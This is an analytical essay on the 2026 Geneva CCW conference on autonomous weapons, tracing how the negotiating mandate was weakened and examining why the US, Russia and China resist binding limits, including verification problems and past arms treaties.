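The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributes this to a dispute over observer rights. In Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, says the dispute was specifically over the European Union's right to speak. The conference never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure, and delegates spent the entire week in informal session. Rauf does not blame Russia alone. He says many delegations increasingly regard the EU as disruptive and hypocritical because it speaks forcefully about Ukraine but says comparatively little about Gaza.

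Peru, whose ambassador chaired the committee on autonomous weapons, proposed a draft mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority backed that goal early in the week, according to Løvold, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding result. Before the meeting, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) had reported that most of the 128 parties supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. One diplomat told Le Poidevin that a hybrid with binding and non-binding parts was also possible.

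Løvold followed the changes in the text over the last two days.

| Stage | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
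| Friday night | First a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Once the word "protocol" was gone, the parties no longer had to aim for new law, because an instrument, unlike a protocol, could be a declaration or a list of good practices. The final text also omits "prohibitions and restrictions", which would at least have settled what sort of content the instrument should have. Guterres had used almost the same phrase in his message to the conference, when he urged governments to negotiate a binding agreement.

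Russia's conduct on the last night closely matched its papers. By two in the morning the treaty's supporters had given up the promise of a binding result, yet Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its resistance therefore went beyond the question of legal force, as it had in its 2024 submission. Delegates told one another in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The claim may have been true or a bargaining tactic, and nobody outside the delegation can easily tell which.

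The United States' role in weakening the text is less clear. Løvold blames both countries in his headline and describes them as chipping away at the text together. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise attributes the watered-down agreement to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. But the specific objections that Løvold reports from the final hours came from Russia, and Rauf also says that "prohibitions and restrictions" were dropped at Russia's insistence. The American delegation may have needed to do little by then, because an open-ended process without a commitment to binding rules was close to what it had asked for in September.

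China hardly appears in these accounts. Løvold does not mention it, Le Poidevin does not list it among the opponents, and Deen writes that the strongest resistance came mostly from the United States and Russia. The conference adopted the final text by consensus, so China evidently did not veto it. Its statements and silence could mean that it quietly supported the majority's draft, or that it was content to let Russia take the blame for an outcome that also suited China.

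Almost everything known about the last two days comes from people in or near a closed room. Løvold works for Lex International, favours a treaty, and relies partly on what unnamed delegates told him in the corridors. Rauf gave his personal views. Their accounts agree on the main changes of wording, which makes them somewhat more credible, but none of the three governments has published its own account of that night.

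The parties will meet in 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" the instrument. Løvold thinks that Russia and the United States got what they wanted, because either can still veto any move towards binding rules in the CCW. He quotes Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, who called the result a "damp squib". There is considerable support for that view in the record since 2021. Each time the group has finished a mandate, the parties have agreed to continue without committing themselves to a treaty.

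The wording does allow more than the previous mandate, though. From 2023 the group could only formulate "elements of an instrument", and it now has to produce the instrument itself. The wording does not prevent the parties from adopting the finished text as a protocol in 2028 if nobody objects by then. They would start from a characterisation that all of them, including China, Russia and the United States, have accepted.

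Russia and the United States have given no sign that they would let this happen, so the treaty's prospects may depend on whether its supporters are willing to negotiate outside the CCW. Rauf says the most committed states are increasingly prepared to do so if the next two years produce nothing. He points to the Oslo Process, in which a group of governments negotiated the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW after talks there stalled. The United States, China and Russia never joined that treaty.

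## Why major militaries avoid binding limits

A treaty on autonomous weapons would be unusually hard to verify, because most of what it would limit is software. The same drone can fly under remote control or choose its own target. An inspector might find nothing in the hardware to show which it would do, and a crew could switch modes with a software update shortly before launch.

Even battlefield evidence may not show whether a weapon attacked without human control. In March 2021 a UN panel suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control. Many journalists called this the first use of autonomous weapons in battle. The manufacturer's chief executive replied that the drone cannot attack unless an operator pushes a button. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous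 Weapons* that it is difficult to verify which mode the drones were in.

### The price of inspection

Suppose, for illustration, that a government gains 10 if it breaks a treaty unnoticed and loses 15 if others catch it. If the chance of detection is *p*, its expected gain from cheating is 10(1 − *p*) − 15*p*, or 10 − 25*p*, which is positive if *p* is below 40%. If foreign intelligence agencies had only a 10% chance of noticing, the government could expect to gain 7.5, and its rivals would need inspections to raise that chance to at least 40%.

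A satellite photograph may be enough to verify a limit on battleships, but inspectors verifying a limit on autonomous drones would have to read the targeting code, confirm that the drones in the depot run it, and return often, since the software can be updated in minutes. They would also learn which signals the drones use to identify targets, such as a certain radar signature or engine noise, and their own army could use that knowledge to build decoys. An inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would therefore help an enemy defeat the weapon.

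*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) presents a general theory of this problem, using a formal model in which one state can arm in secret and another can respond with sanctions, an arms build-up of its own or war. For a deal to hold, monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter cheating, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. In the example above, deterring cheating requires at least a 40% chance of detection. If inspections that achieved even 30% would dangerously expose the host's defences, no level of inspection could satisfy both sides, and they would arm instead.

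In the model, if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a deal would leave neither side militarily worse off than having no deal, and both would save the cost of arming. On this account, the obstacle to arms control is that inspectors cannot avoid seeing other secrets, rather than hostility alone.

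Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worst for weapons that are small, quick to deploy and similar to civilian products, and for states that keep many secrets near the weapons. They contrast warships with cyber weapons, and targeting software is much more like a cyber weapon. An army that had secretly written and tested such software could install it on thousands of existing drones within days, leaving its rivals little time to respond even if they noticed.

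The historical evidence comes from three settings that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. During the Cold War, most American–Soviet agreements covered arms that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory.

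None of these cases involved software, and the theory fits the Geneva talks only in part. It explains why a verified ban on developing autonomous weapons would be hard to get. But Russia has also called talks on voluntary "rules of behaviour" premature. Such rules would not require inspections of Russian bases, so Russia must have some reason to object besides fear of inspection.

### Which states support a ban

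Rosendorf (2021), in *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots*, compared national positions from a time when some 30 countries wanted a pre-emptive ban, to find what the supporters had in common. He expected states to favour banning a new weapon when they lacked the means or the incentive to develop it. The data fit this expectation, since the more money and technology a country had, the less likely it was to support a ban. Countries with a strong humanitarian orientation, or with long involvement in certain arms control agreements, were more likely to support one. Both democracies and autocracies were less likely to support a ban than regimes that mix features of the two.

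The last result is a reason not to explain the whole dispute by type of government, since the democratic United States and autocratic Russia are on the same side. But the study compares countries at a single point in time, so it cannot show that wealth causes opposition. Many rich countries are also American allies, for instance, and may follow Washington's lead. The "support" variable does not measure how narrow a ban a government wants. China has money and technology but can still say it wants a ban because it defines autonomous weapons so narrowly.

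Positions have moved a long way since then. *The Political Landscape* (2025) cites the campaign monitor Automated Decision Research, which counted 129 of 195 countries in favour of a binding instrument, 12 against and 54 undecided. Some of the increase comes from a change in the question, which now covers governments that want binding rules but not a complete ban. Still, countries have not become poorer or less technically capable since 2021, so capacity cannot account for the shift. Repeating Rosendorf's analysis with today's positions could show whether capacity still separates the remaining opponents from everyone else.

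Votes in the UN General Assembly offer a rough test of the capacity explanation. Eleven states abstained when the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. Human Rights Watch (2024) noted that four of them, China, Iran, Israel and Turkey, were investing heavily in military AI, which fits the explanation. But Madagascar, Niger and South Sudan, which do not develop advanced weapons, also abstained.

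Rosendorf has since studied public opinion with Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Anja Dahlmann. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes their survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. It reports that information about risks affected people similarly in all four countries, the enemy's identity made no significant difference, and Chinese respondents were the most supportive of using autonomous weapons overall. Popular fear of a particular rival therefore seems unlikely to be pushing governments away from a treaty, although officials may well fear rivals more than the public does.

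### Rivalry and status

Case studies can get closer to what officials think. Bode and colleagues compared American, Chinese and Russian statements in Geneva with each country's defence policies and weapons programmes, and observed the expert group at work. They found that competition among the three countries shaped each one's position differently.

In the United States, the important change came in November 2014, when Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced what became known as the Third Offset Strategy. It aimed to preserve American military superiority over China and Russia through new technology, above all robotics, autonomy and AI. American diplomats had at first been fairly willing to discuss the dangers of autonomous weapons, but as the rivalry intensified, they spent more time on the benefits. Their humanitarian case for the weapons may have been sincere, but it also suited a military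 that was spending more on this technology than any other.

Chinese officials worried about the same American lead. They warned that advanced states might use autonomous weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony", and Bode and colleagues think that Beijing saw a ban as a way to hold its adversaries back. But the same fear also gives China a reason to build its own weapons. According to Zeng's (2025) study of Chinese debates about American AI, anxiety over the United States' success has accelerated China's own plans, and Chinese strategists talk mostly of catching up. China's narrowly defined ban, which Qiao-Franco and Bode also examined, would restrain its adversaries while leaving it room to build.

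More recent work supports Kania's view that China's ambiguity is deliberate. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) surveys official, military and academic writing in China and concludes that the country uses ambiguity to balance international cooperation against national security. It also finds a lively debate about ethics, in which writers prefer standards set by each sovereign state to universal ones and understand human control as control led by the Communist Party. A treaty that defined human control for everyone would conflict with these views and with China's use of ambiguity.

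Russia's position is harder to explain by self-interest alone, because Russia trails both the United States and China in AI, and a government that expects to stay behind has good reason to want limits on the leaders. Bode and colleagues therefore also consider status, drawing on work by their co-author Anna Nadibaidze. She interpreted Russian statements to the CCW from 2014 to early 2022 and connected them to the leadership's view of Russia as a great power, entitled to an equal say in any rules that affect it. That self-image would explain why Russian diplomats complain so often that others are "politicising" the subject, and why they are so attached to a forum where Russia has a veto. It would also explain their hostility to voluntary codes, which the theory about inspections cannot explain.

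But the same statements fit a simpler account, in which Russia hopes to catch up and wants no restrictions in the meantime. Diplomats' speeches can't show which account is right, because a diplomat would probably say much the same whether motivated by pride or calculation. Helping to write the rules might soften the position of a government worried about its status, but would not soften that of one that wanted to avoid restrictions. Russia took part in drafting the elements for three years and still refused the word "negotiate", which somewhat favours the simpler account.

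The East Asia Institute, a South Korean think tank, gave three reasons why the United States and Russia weakened the expert group's report in September 2026, as summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026). It cited the Trump administration's scepticism about international oversight of AI, Russia's distrust of Western-led norms, and the position the two countries share in arms control as nuclear powers with permanent seats on the Security Council. The Trump administration's scepticism is a persuasive explanation because it fits the timing of the American change of vote in 2025. The shared position is a weaker one, because France also has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat, yet it joined the countries that were ready to negotiate.

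The same article cites a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to the closed drafting session and changed the text faster than smaller delegations could follow. Large military powers have more to lose from a treaty and can send larger delegations to prevent one.

### What each military would give up

The benefits of autonomy have become more concrete since the talks began. When an enemy jams the radio link to a remotely piloted drone, the crew loses control of the drone. One that can finish the attack alone is still useful, and one operator can launch several of them. These advantages raise the gain from cheating. If the gain in the earlier calculation were 30 instead of 10, cheating would be worthwhile whenever the chance of detection was below two-thirds.

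American forces reportedly used AI to help select targets in their 2026 air strikes on Iran, which reportedly let them hit an unprecedented number. Accounts of civilian casualties followed. A ban on LAWS would not restrict such software, but a requirement that a person properly review every target would reduce its main attraction, speed, because careful review takes time. That requirement was among those dropped from the September report.

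In early 2023, Bode and colleagues noted that observers had seen little use of AI or autonomy by Russian forces in Ukraine. By April 2026, the Lieber Institute described Russia as actively deploying semi-autonomous systems there. Russia opposed new rules in both periods, so its resistance cannot rest only on the weapons it already had. It looks more like a wish to keep its options open.

Evidence about China's weapons comes from exhibitions and product descriptions, since its army has not used them in a war that outsiders could observe. Bode and colleagues list three Chinese loitering munitions, the CM-501, CH-901 and WS-43, that can reportedly fly autonomously and identify and locate targets. China's proposed ban would probably not cover any of them, whereas two-tier rules would at least restrict where and for how long an army could use them.

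### Weapon bans that the major powers accepted

All three governments have given up some weapons, so they do not reject binding limits on principle.

| Treaty | United States, China and Russia | Routine inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | All three are parties | No |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | All three are parties | Yes |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | All three are parties | No |
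| Anti-personnel landmines, 1997 | None is a party | No |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | None is a party | No |

A weapon's military usefulness is a much better guide than inspb provisions to which arms treaties the United States, China and Russia joined and which they refused. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reviewed past attempts at arms control. They argue that success depends on whether control is politically feasible and how desirable it is, meaning how horrible a weapon seems compared with its military value. Blinding lasers were an easy case because governments found them cruel and armies saw no real need for them. Landmines and cluster munitions, by contrast, had an established place in the war plans of all three countries.

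The claim that militaries give up only useless weapons risks being circular, because it is easy to call a weapon useless after armies have given it up. Expanding bullets are a good test. Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, points out that these bullets had clear military uses and that British forces had fired them in colonial wars, but that states banned them in 1899 and have largely kept to the ban. However, the United States never joined that declaration, and armies gave up little by accepting the ban, since their soldiers still had ordinary bullets.

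Autonomous weapons are militarily useful, which makes them more like landmines than blinding lasers. Unlike either, they also depend on AI, which CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) describes as a general-purpose technology with countless civilian applications. The paper concludes that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, but that limits on particular uses may be possible. If usefulness determines which limits states accept, the major powers would be most likely to accept a ban on weapons that no commander wants, which is roughly what China has proposed.

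### Treaties without them, and whether they work

Other governments stopped waiting for agreement in the CCW and negotiated the landmine and cluster munition treaties outside it, with no state holding a veto. Canada led the talks on landmines, and Norway and Ireland led those on cluster munitions. Bode and colleagues recommend a similar approach for autonomous weapons. They also mention the General Assembly, which can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority and did so for the arms trade in 2013 and nuclear weapons in 2017. They do not expect the three powers to join, but they hope a treaty would gradually make the weapons less respectable, and so make owning or using them politically harder even for governments that stay outside it.

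This is also the main answer to the verification problem. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that earlier disarmament treaties show a complete ban to be achievable and effective. Inspectors do not need to catch every violation if the penalty for those discovered is large enough. In the calculation, raising the penalty from 15 to 90 lowers the chance of detection needed to deter a violation from 40% to 10%. A rule on use may also be easier to enforce than one on software, because investigators can study wreckage, video and the pattern of attacks. However, the Kargu-2 case shows how uncertain their findings can be.

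Sceptics reply that governments are seldom punished for breaking treaties. In August 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argued that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps complying long after its opponents have stopped. If there is no penalty for being caught, cheating is worthwhile even when detection is almost certain. The sceptics' best example is the biological weapons treaty, which the Soviet Union joined and then violated by secretly running an enormous germ weapons programme for years.

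Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to overturn it. This overstates the case, since Washington and Moscow had opposing aims throughout the Cold War, yet limited missiles when each could see what the other was doing. The narrower complaint that cheating goes unpunished is harder to dismiss. Recent events have also weakened the idea that stigma restrains states. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had accepted the norm against landmines, but they left the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack and thought they might need the weapon.

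Waiting also has a drawback, according to Bode and colleagues, because armies set standards through what they build and use, whether or not diplomats agree on any. They give the example of air defence, where operators often have only a few seconds to veto an attack and may not understand how the computer chose the target. No government announced that this level of human control was enough, but militaries have come to treat it as normal.
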